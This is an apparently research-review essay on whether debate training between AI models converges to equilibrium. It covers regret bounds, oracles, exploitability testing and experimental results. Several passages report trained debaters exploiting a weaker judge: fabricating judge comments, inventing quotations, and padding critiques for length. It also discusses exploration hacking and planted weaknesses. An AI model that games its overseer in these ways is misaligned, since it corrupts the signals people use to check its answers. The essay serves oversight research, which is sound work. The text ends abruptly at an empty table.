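In a deep argument, a wrong answer can lower Alice's payoff so little that the guarantees only apply to debaters who are extremely close to equilibrium. Gradient training may stall or cycle long before it gets that close. No-regret learning, an older family of methods, provably reaches an approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a finite list of strategies. These methods adjust the probability of each strategy instead of the weights of a network, so they don't get stuck in local optima. They are hard to apply to debate because its list of strategies is so long.

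### How low regret produces an equilibrium

A player's average regret is how much more they would have earned per round by playing the best single fixed strategy against the opponent's past play. Suppose Bob accepts every answer for 1,000 rounds of the toy game while Alice always lies. He loses 0.6 per round, and thorough checking would have earned him 1 per round, so his average regret is 1.6. A no-regret method brings average regret down to zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

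Now suppose both players learn for T rounds, using strategies A₁ to A_T and B₁ to B_T, and each ends with an average regret of at most r. Let ū be Alice's average payoff over those rounds. Let Ā be the strategy of picking one of A₁ to A_T at random before each debate and playing it to the end, and define B̄ in the same way for Bob. Facing each of Bob's past strategies once gives the same average payoff as facing one picked at random, so a fixed strategy A′ would have earned Alice u(A′, B̄) per round. The two limits on regret are therefore

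u(A′, B̄) ≤ ū + r for every A′, and
u(Ā, B′) ≥ ū − r for every B′.

Setting B′ = B̄ in the second line gives ū ≤ u(Ā, B̄) + r. Putting that into the first line gives

u(A′, B̄) ≤ u(Ā, B̄) + 2r,

so Alice can't gain more than 2r by leaving Ā. Setting A′ = Ā in the first line gives the matching limit for Bob. The average strategies are a 2r-approximate equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove an exact version for a wider class of games: the players' possible gains add up to the sum of their average regrets.

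For debate, regret also limits the error rate directly. Honest play would have earned Alice at least v − c in every round, so ū is at least v − c − r. If γ is her average error rate over the whole of training, Bob's good reply to Ā would have held her to v − γΔ + η, so ū is at most v − γΔ + η + r. Together these give

γ ≤ (2r + η + c) / Δ.

This is half the 4r that would appear in the bound if we treated the average strategies as an equilibrium with a slack of 2r.

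The best possible learning methods reduce average regret r in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds against an opponent who may do anything. The following estimates assume that the constant is 1 and ignore the size of the game. At depth 5, the prover-estimator theorem allows a slack of 2.4 in a million, so r must fall to 1.2 in a million, which takes about 7 × 10¹¹ rounds. The direct bound reduces this to about 1.7 × 10¹¹. At depth 10, both round counts are a million times larger. Doubly-efficient debate has a payoff gap of 1 and tolerates a slack of 0.025, which takes 6,400 rounds.

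### Learning at each decision separately

A debate is an *extensive-form game*: the players move in turns, and the possible courses of play form a tree. Players may not know where in the tree they are. In poker, for example, all the deals that give a player the same cards look alike to that player at the start. Positions that a player can't tell apart form an *information set*, and the player must choose moves with the same probabilities at all of them. A debate also has positions that look alike to a player if only Alice knows where her argument is flawed.

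Listing every complete strategy for such a game would be hopeless even for poker, since a strategy specifies a move at every information set. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, avoid this by learning at each information set separately. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeats three steps:

1. For each action at each information set, calculate how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there.
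2. Weight the result by the probability that chance and the opponent would have allowed play to reach that information set if the player had tried to get there, and add it to a running total.
3. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals, or evenly if there are none.

If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, for example, the player chooses them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. With M information sets, at most K actions at each and a payoff range of D, the average regret after T rounds satisfies

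r ≤ D × M × √K / √T.

They tried the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. By grouping similar hands, they reduced the game from about 10¹⁸ positions to 1.65 × 10¹², with 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, an ideal opponent in the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Here the bound above allows a regret of more than 1,000 times the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Learning can do far better than a general bound suggests, though Zinkevich and colleagues also have a tighter bound for poker.

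Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A debater who writes such a text one token at a time faces about 10^4,694 decision points. The bound guarantees nothing unless the number of rounds is more than 9,000 digits long.

Grouping similar arguments, as the poker researchers grouped hands, would reduce the number of strategies. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, grants that many sentences mean the same thing but notes that the number left is still exponential. He puts the number of strategies in a debate at 2^1,000, perhaps an underestimate, and adds that none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject are useful for a game of that size. Grouping also has drawbacks. The poker result covers only opponents who stay within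 the simplified game, and a debater who groups a decisive refutation with the weak arguments it resembles can no longer choose it over them.

### Asking an AI for the best reply

The remaining option is to have an AI system search for good strategies instead of using the list. Theorists model this search as an *oracle*, a procedure that returns an answer in one step. A *pure optimisation oracle* takes the opponent's past play and returns the strategy that would have done best against it.

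Always playing the best response to an opponent's past moves makes a debater predictable, and the opponent can exploit this. In the game where Alice hides a flaw in one of two sub-claims, suppose Bob always challenges the one where she has hidden more flaws so far. If Alice knows this, she can put each new flaw in the other sub-claim, and Bob will miss every time. He would have found about half the flaws by always challenging the same sub-claim.

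*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) gives a faster method that uses the oracle more cleverly. If each player has N strategies, it finds an approximate equilibrium in time proportional to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the required accuracy. Without the oracle, the time is proportional to N. Hazan and Koren also prove that no method can be much faster than √N in general, even if both players have oracles and each call takes a single step. With 10^4,699 strategies, √N is still more than 10^2,349.

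In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) get around this barrier with a *smooth optimisation oracle*, which adds a random bonus to each strategy's past total before picking the highest. The simplest way to use it is Kalai and Vempala's follow-the-perturbed-leader, which calls the oracle once per round and plays the strategy it returns. In the two-sub-claim game, over 10,000 rounds, the bonuses average about 120 points. If Alice has hidden one more flaw in the first sub-claim than in the second, Bob is about equally likely to challenge either, and she can't predict which he will choose. If she has hidden 1,000 more in the first, the bonuses rarely change his choice and he challenges it nearly every time.

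With N strategies and T rounds, the average regret of this method is of order √(ln N / T), so the size of the game now matters only through ln N, which is about 10,800 for texts of 1,000 tokens. With the constant set to 1, reaching a slack of 0.025 takes about 69 million rounds, and a slack of 2.4 in a million takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁵. These figures treat one text as one strategy. A debater needs a suitable text for every question, so with a million unrelated questions both ln N and the number of rounds would be a million times larger. A network that applies what it learns on one question to others might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

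Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also limits *internal regret*, which is what a player would have gained by always replacing one particular strategy with another. It needs slightly more than T oracle calls per round. Limiting internal regret mainly helps in games that aren't zero-sum, where it leads to a stronger kind of equilibrium. They note that limiting ordinary regret is enough for debate.

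The oracle is the weak point for debate because it has to search 10^4,699 texts, each with its own bonus, in one step. For one choice of random bonuses, this search is provably equivalent to sampling each strategy with probability proportional to e^(η × its total past payoff), where η is a step size. A language model also samples from exponentials of scores, but its scores reflect how likely it is to write a text, which may have little to do with the payoff that text would have earned.

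A Bob who finds a decisive refutation in one debate out of a million is therefore not a smooth oracle. If he never finds it, his regret may still vanish relative to the strategies he can find, and he and Alice will reach the equilibrium of a smaller game that lacks the refutation, where she may be able to lie without penalty. Randomised best replies can stop the players from cycling through strategies, but they don't solve the exploration problem. In his talk, Hazan calls the algorithm "not yet practical" and sees more promise in the ideas behind it.

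### The debate experiment

To test one of those ideas, Chen and colleagues added randomness to debates between language models. They drew 100 questions at random from the easier half of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judge saw only the debate. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played all three roles.

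A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round the judge either asked for more or voted, and in both cases gave a probability for each answer, which served as the debaters' reward. The researchers compared four versions:

- In the control version, every model always wrote its most likely next token.
- With reward noise, each debater saw the judge's probabilities with separate random errors, which had a standard deviation of 0.2.
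- With debater sampling, the debaters chose their words at random from the model's distribution, at a temperature of 0.8.
- The combined version used both kinds of randomness.

All three kinds of randomness raised the share of correct verdicts. The combined version had the largest gain and the only significant one (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The judge also abstained less often (p = 0.035). In the control version, the judge's probabilities often stayed close to 50–50, and in every version it nearly always asked to continue until the fifth round forced a vote.

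This evidence is weak. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, and the researchers compared three versions with the control. With 100 questions in each version, p = 0.045 corresponds to a gain of at most about 12 percentage points. More importantly, the debaters followed written instructions without any training and carried nothing over from one debate to the next, so they could not learn to reduce their regret. The judge may have done better simply because sampled arguments were more varied and less repetitive. The result gives some reason to avoid deterministic debaters, but it doesn't show that language models can act as smooth oracles or that debates between them approach equilibrium.

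### A small set of good arguments

Most of the 10^4,699 texts are gibberish. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) ask whether players can exploit this. They assume each player has a small, unknown set of h good strategies. Any strategy in the set earns at least 1 per round whatever the opponent does, and any other strategy earns less than 1.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary strategy and adds best replies to a list during the first few rounds. A best reply always comes from the good set, because any good strategy would have earned more than any bad one in every round. The algorithm then runs an ordinary learning method on the short list. It limits *swap regret*, the most a player could have gained by replacing each strategy with a different one in hindsight. After T rounds, total swap regret is of order √(T h³ ln h), which does not depend on N. A second version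 also keeps ordinary regret to about √(T ln N) when no good set exists.

The improvement has limited value for debate because ordinary regret is enough in a zero-sum game. With h = 16 good strategies, h³ ln h already exceeds 10,800, and from there on the general bound on ordinary regret is better, ignoring constants.

The assumption also describes the easy part of the search. Grammatical, relevant arguments beat gibberish against almost any opponent, but a pretrained language model already writes them. Finding the one relevant argument that exposes a particular lie is harder. That argument may be worthless against every other Alice, so an assumption about strategies that do well against everyone doesn't help find it. Fluent, misleading arguments might also belong to the good set. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too restrictive in other domains. They have not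 run experiments, and they leave versions for language models to future work.

### The average strategy and the last checkpoint

Even where all of this works, the guarantee from low regret covers only the average strategies. The current strategies may keep cycling, as they do in the hiding game with two sub-claims, or even behave chaotically, as Cai and colleagues point out.

Developers normally deploy the last checkpoint, the version of the network saved at the end of training. Averaging the weights of all checkpoints doesn't produce the average strategy, because a network's behaviour isn't linear in its weights. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) say in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks. One approximation, neural fictitious self-play, trains a second network to imitate the first one's behaviour throughout training, which adds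 any errors the second network makes.

A developer could also keep every checkpoint and pick one at random. If only Alice's answers matter, a single draw is enough. The expected error rate of the chosen checkpoint is the average error rate over training, which the bound on γ covers. The bound does not give the last checkpoint the same guarantee. If the average error rate is 5%, Alice could have answered every question correctly for the first 95% of training and every question wrongly since then. However, a developer who picks at random may have to deploy a system that is much less capable than the latest one.

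The alternative is a method whose current strategies converge, a property called *last-iterate convergence*. Cai and colleagues obtain one from any method whose averages converge. Each player plays the running average of the strategies the original method has produced so far. The original method still needs the payoffs its strategies would have earned against the opponent's latest strategy. The player can calculate these from the payoffs against the opponent's running averages because payoffs are linear. If a strategy would earn 0.50 against the average of the opponent's first nine strategies and 0.52 against the average of the first ten, it would earn 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70 against the tenth alone.

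This gives a slack of order ln N / T when each player learns, after every round, what all of its strategies would have earned. In real debates, a player sees only the payoff of the argument it made, which is called *bandit feedback*. The subtraction then multiplies any error in the tenth estimate by ten and any error in the millionth by a million, and the slack falls only as T^(−1/5).

Fiegel and colleagues show that part of this slowdown is unavoidable. If Bob challenges the two sub-claims equally often, Alice earns the same wherever she puts the flaw, so she learns nothing from her payoffs. The closer one player gets to equilibrium, the less the other can learn. Fiegel and colleagues prove that if each player sees only its own payoffs, the root-mean-square distance of the last strategies from equilibrium can't shrink faster than T^(−1/4). They also give a method that comes close to that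 rate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends it to a broader range of strategy sets.

The table shows the number of rounds that each rate implies, with constants set to 1 and the size of the game left out.

| Guarantee | Slack after T rounds | Rounds to reach 0.05 | Rounds to reach 2.4 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
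| Average strategies, each with regret 1/√T | 2/√T | 1,600 | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Last strategies, bandit feedback (Cai and colleagues) | T^(−1/5) | 3.2 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Last strategies, bandit feedback (Fiegel and colleagues) | T^(−1/4) | 160,000 | 3 × 10²² |
| Last strategies, all payoffs known | 1/T | 20 | 420,000 |

Debaters may be able to avoid the T^(−1/4) limit. Fiegel and colleagues note that the limit depends on players not seeing each other's moves, and debaters read everything the opponent writes. In a small game, a player could use the opponent's moves to estimate the whole payoff table and get back to a rate close to 1/√T. Debaters can't use this method because their table would have 10^4,699 rows.

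The limit also applies only if every strategy produced during learning has to be close to equilibrium. A developer who trains a system once and then deploys it needs just one good strategy at the end. But in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, the system keeps learning during deployment. Each new checkpoint answers real questions, so a guarantee about the average strategy doesn't protect users who get answers from a bad checkpoint.

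### Pools of opponents and plain policy gradients

Two older methods compute a full best reply at each stage instead of taking gradient steps. In *fictitious play*, each new strategy is a best reply to the average of the opponent's past strategies. *Double oracle* solves a small game limited to the strategies found so far, computes each player's best reply to that solution, adds those replies to the game and solves it again. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a version of double oracle that uses reinforcement learning to find the replies.

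In the toy game, players who move one step at a time get stuck in the cell where Alice always lies and Bob accepts everything, but double oracle escapes it. Bob adds thorough checking, his best reply to constant lying, and Alice then adds honesty, her best reply to thorough checking. In the game between these four strategies, Alice is honest, Bob checks often enough to keep her honest, and neither player has a better reply to add.

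For language models, each of those best replies would require a complete training run. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) notes that both methods can also need a great many stages. The procedure stops when training finds no better reply, which can happen either because none exists or because training failed to find one.

Rudolph and colleagues compared these approaches with ordinary *policy gradients*, which make an action more likely after it earns a high reward. Many researchers had assumed that policy gradients fail in games with hidden information, because best replies cycle. The team wrote programs to compute exact exploitability in five games, including versions of noughts and crosses and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets. Across 7,000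 training runs, deep-learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation all failed to beat three standard policy-gradient methods. PSRO did well only occasionally, and in only one game.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that this settles the question. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each family, and each run lasted only 10 million steps. The result is still encouraging for debate, because developers already use policy gradients to train language models. It also suggests that an algorithm can play well even if no one has proved that it converges.

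What may make policy gradients work in these games is an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable play, combined with a limit on the size of each update. In the hiding game, with a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward. An entropy bonus of 0.1 pulls each player about 1% of the way back toward an even choice at every step, so

x → 0.99x − 0.1y
y → 0.99y + 0.1x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium now shrinks by a factor of 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 per step, the same rate as with extragradient steps.

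The equilibrium of that game is the most random play possible, so the entropy bonus leads the players to it. In debate, the bonus also rewards Alice for choosing randomly between right and wrong answers. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question lowers her payoff by 1/4,096 if Bob plays well. With an entropy bonus of 0.01, her best policy would be to answer wrongly 49% of the time. To get that down to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the bonus to about 0.00008. A bonus that small barely stops the players from circling the equilibrium. In the hiding game, even with the best step size, they would need about 200 million steps to halve their distance from it.

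## What trained players show about distance from equilibrium

Rudolph and colleagues could compute exact exploitability because their games were small. Nobody appears to have measured it for debates between language models, so the evidence on how close training brings these models to equilibrium is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments that track whether the players stop improving and whether Alice's answers get better.

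### Training debaters under a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The same network plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a short critique. A weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, judges whether Alice's final answer is right. It rules on each debate eight times. Alice's reward is the share of rulings in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

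They compared this with training Alice on the judge's rulings alone, without Bob, and with training her directly on the answer key. On problems kept out of training, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge's rulings alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

The bigger difference came after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). About 30% of the way through training, she was inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob roughly 90% of the time. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

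Honest answers did fairly well here, although the players were imperfect. But we can infer little from the error rate about how far the players were from equilibrium. At its peak, debate training left 25.3% of answers wrong, and training on the answer key still left 22.7% wrong. If 22.7% is the limit of the model's ability, only 2.6 percentage points of the errors are due to the debate. The evidence also comes from only four debate runs, three runs without Bob and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate confidence because they treat several solutions to the same problem as independent.

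### Whether the players settled

Kenton and colleagues tested saved versions of each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, because the win rate in self-play can hold steady while both players are still changing at the same pace. If a later Alice beats the same Bob more often than an earlier Alice did, she is still improving. By this test, Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. They had cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable.

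This is encouraging, because gradient training can make players circle an equilibrium indefinitely even in a game with two sub-claims. But it is a weak test of how close the players are to the equilibrium, since play at a bad local equilibrium would look just as stable. The opponents came from the same run, at most 5% of training away, so they could reveal only weaknesses that a neighbouring version could already exploit. If Bob never tries a particular refutation at the 40% mark, he probably doesn't at the 45% mark either.

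Because Bob's reward levelled off early, the team checked whether he could do better. They fixed Alice as a standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model and trained only Bob, with the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So Bob can recognise errors that he struggles to convince the judge of.

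Other work suggests that finding errors is the easier part to learn. *DeepCritic* (2025) trained a critic on 4,500 long critiques and then by reinforcement learning, which made it better at identifying errors on a range of benchmarks. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded a critic both for correct judgements and for feedback that led to better solutions. Neither critic had to persuade a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges. If no critique would change the judge's verdict, the penalty that Bob fails to impose is part of his shortfall η, and training him for longer won't remove it.

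Guan and Hou write that the agents in their trial of prover-estimator debate "converge to degenerate strategies". But Alice barely changed, so the trial is weak evidence about which strategies agents would reach if they learned successfully. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match truth labels from a stronger model rather than to win.

### What Bob learns to do to the judge

The default instructions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way when his instructions told him to attack. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

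Bob behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. When the team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy substantially, nearly to the level she had reached without one under the stronger judge.

All these runs limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge unless the rules restrict the players. If Bob wins whatever Alice answers, she gains almost nothing from being right, so the payoff gap Δ is close to zero and even an exact equilibrium guarantees nothing about her answers.

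Alice can still learn to answer correctly against a dishonest Bob if his tricks work better on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose he gets the judge to reject 60% of her right answers and 80% of her wrong ones. A right answer still earns her 0.2 more on average than a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. This may explain a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, in which Alice's accuracy rose while Bob learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. A user who only needs Alice's answers might accept this, but anyone who relies on the debates to check an answer could not.

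People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge 68 debates about detective mysteries. A language model wrote the debates using tricks such as jargon and length, which influenced people's judgements. No debater learned these tricks through training, so the result shows what a trained Bob could exploit, but not how readily he would find it.

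Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. They call this a relatively mild test. An instruction gives a model no reason of its own to resist training, so the result is little evidence against exploration hacking.

### Whether Bob has to be trained at all

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The group then calculated what would happen if Alice picked the best of several solutions and Bob picked the most damaging of several critiques. Generating the texts for one question took more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions,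 on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

On the programming questions, picking the solution the judge liked best raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding Bob's critique prevented this. Letting him choose the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of using his first, made no measurable difference to her accuracy. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

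Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Bob. In their preliminary runs, debate against a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. Both findings could be right. Choosing the best of ten texts for one question doesn't help Alice on the next, but training lets her discover a trick that works on every question, and a fixed Bob can't adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues found signs that tricks for persuading the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

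Arcadia Alignment say their results are inconclusive, partly because sampling noise would hide small gains. Their method misses a refutation that Bob almost never writes, as does training on sampled debates.

### Earlier experiments with debate

The best-known debate experiments of 2024 mostly prompted debaters instead of training them. Khan and colleagues gave debaters a passage that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues got more mixed results when debaters didn't have this advantage. Both teams strengthened their debaters by generating several arguments and selecting one. According to Arcadia Alignment, Khan's team selected the argument the judge preferred, with a placeholder for the opponent's turn, while Kenton's team asked a language model which argument was most persuasive.

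In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred one of two texts. The debates were about passages hidden from the judge, and the researchers measured a debater's skill by how often it beat other saved versions. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, a co-author reports that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and that no other method they tested produced a significant gain of this kind. However, the experiment assigned each debater a side, so it couldn't show whether training would lead Alice to choose the honest answer. The skill measure also gives little indication of how a debater would fare against an opponent built specifically to beat it.

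The players in the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues were not trained. The judge was an image classifier that tried to identify a handwritten digit from six of its bright pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. A tree-search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate their outcomes. The liar could try all nine false digits on every image and won if any of them succeeded. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, this fell to 74.4%.

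That experiment includes a small measurement of how much imperfect play hurts the honest player. With one search for each false digit, the honest player won 87.7% of the time, and averaging over three searches raised this to 88.9%. Random mistakes in the search helped the liar, who could keep the best of nine results. Most of the remaining losses, which made up 11.1% of games, probably occurred because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player had no way to show a dark gap where an 8 would have had a line. Successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels were more spread out.

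The human debates were less encouraging. Barnes and colleagues found that free-form debates didn't work reliably even when very capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Obfuscated arguments, which the team's rule changes didn't stop, also came up without anyone designing a test to produce them. The debaters were a handful of people who looked for weaknesses by thinking about the rules. Training searches far more widely, so it might find the same strategy, although the AI experiments so far have used short exchanges that leave little room for obfuscated arguments.

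### When one side is stronger

Debaters may also differ in skill from each other or from whoever oversees them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a comparison by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and wargames. Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about ten out of eleven possible points. At the same rating gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

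Unequal skill thus harms debate less than it harms the alternatives. However, Kenton and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters, found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) also trained the judge. Using school mathematics problems, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They then trained a larger model to convince the verifier in two roles, a helpful one that gives correct solutions and a sneaky one that gives wrong ones. They repeated these two stages several times. The verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. The training relied on an answer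 key, which developers won't have for the questions that need debate. But alternating the stages is useful for measurement, because each new sneaky model is trained to fool a fixed verifier.

### What happened in Go

Irving and colleagues compared debate to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go through self-play, with the rules of the game as the judge. They saw its success as a reason to be confident that debate could produce superhuman performance. Researchers have since measured the exploitability of players trained this way most thoroughly in Go.

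In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a self-play program stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. It won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Human players far weaker than KataGo learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

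If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo has an average payoff of 0.94. The value of the game is 0 when the players take each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability at these settings was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Two copies of KataGo playing each other would also have a strategic slack of at least 0.94, even though each would win half the games.

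A program can be this strong and still this exploitable because its rating averages over the positions that ordinary opponents reach. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one type of position, which comes up in one game out of 10,000. Fixing this fault would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, far too little to notice. But an opponent who can bring about that position in every game will always win. Self-play will hardly help to correct the fault if neither copy has learned to reach that position.

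In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on positions from it, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations of it.

Debate differs from Go in several ways, some of which make exploitability a bigger concern and others a smaller one. A debate judge can be fooled, whereas the winner of a Go game is always determined correctly by the rules, so an adversary in debate has more to exploit. But users of a debate-trained system need only Alice's answer, while a Go program has to win its games. If a new Bob could beat an honest Alice by tricking the judge, she would be exploitable but her answers would still be right.

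A weakness in Bob matters when Alice finds it during training, because training then teaches her to lie. Self-play had not taught KataGo to exploit the ring, and an adversary had to be trained to find the attack. Debaters might likewise never find some of each other's weaknesses, in which case Alice could stay honest far from equilibrium. But the developer could no longer justify her honesty with a theorem about approximate equilibria, and Alice might eventually find such a weakness if training continued during deployment.

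### Measuring exploitability in debate

The same kind of attack could be used to test debate. Buhl and colleagues propose freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob, which would be the first half of the test. This shows how much Bob could still gain, but calculating Alice's exploitability from that gain requires the value of the game, which is zero by symmetry in Go but unknown in debate. The second half, freezing Bob and training a new Alice against him, removes the need to know the value, because it cancels out when the two results are combined.

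Suppose Alice averages 0.10 against Bob after ordinary training. A new Bob, B′, holds the frozen Alice to −0.20, and a new Alice, A′, earns 0.25 against the frozen Bob. Then

(exploitability of Alice) + (exploitability of Bob) ≥ u(A′, B) − u(A, B′) = 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45.

Bob's gain of 0.30 is the larger of the two, so the pair's strategic slack is at least 0.30. With a payoff gap of 1, the lowest upper bound the general inequality could give on the error rate is 60%. Alice may make far fewer errors, but the developer can't use near-equilibrium play to prove it.

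A developer also needs to know how the new Bob wins. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a gain of 0.30 means he wins 15 more debates in every 100. On questions with an answer key, the developer can sort these wins. In three of the 15, Bob might expose wrong answers that the old Bob missed, which would show that training stopped too early or got stuck. In the other 12, he might persuade the judge to reject right answers, which would point to a fault in the judge or the rules, and training him further would make the problem worse. In the experiment that came closest to this test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for reaching the true verdict instead of for winning, and their frozen Alice hadn't been through debate training, so the experiment doesn't give a figure for exploitability.

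The measured gain also depends on how hard the new Bob searches. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the true gain is higher. Starting several Bobs from different models would help, since one that starts from Alice's weights may share her blind spots or hold back on purpose. To test the search, a developer could hide a known weakness in a test version of Alice and see how often new Bobs find it. Jang and colleagues hid such a weakness by training models to perform badly after a certain marker. After each repair, the developer has to train a new adversary because, as the Go results show, the old attack may fail while a close variant still works.

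Like Buhl and colleagues' original test, all of these results give only a lower bound on the distance from equilibrium. Proving that no better reply exists would require an exact calculation like Rudolph and colleagues', which is infeasible for a game as large as debate.

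## Whether repeating debates removes the remaining error

If more training no longer lowers the error rate, a developer can still run the same debate several times and combine the verdicts. This takes more computing power and judges' time, but it requires no evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. How much it helps depends on whether errors are independent across runs.

### Voting over several runs

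Suppose each run gives a wrong verdict with probability e, independently of the others, and the developer accepts the majority verdict of n runs, where n is odd. The majority is wrong with probability

M(n, e) = Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs go wrong. With e = 10%, 11 runs reduce the error to about 0.03%.

Now suppose that on a share s of questions every run fails, while the other questions behave as before. The error after n runs is

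s + (1 − s) × M(n, e).

With s = 2%, 11 runs leave an error of 2.03%, and a million runs would still leave 2%.

Each question has its own probability p that a single run gets it wrong. As the number of runs grows, the probability that the majority is wrong goes to 0 if p is below ½ and to 1 if p is above ½. The error of majority voting, averaged over all questions, therefore approaches the share of questions with p above ½, which can be higher than the error of a single run. For example, suppose runs fail 60% of the time on one question in six and never on the rest. A single run is then wrong on 10% of questions, but the majority of 101 runs is wrong on 16.3%.

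| Runs | Every question fails 10% of the time | The same, plus 2% of questions that always fail | One question in six fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
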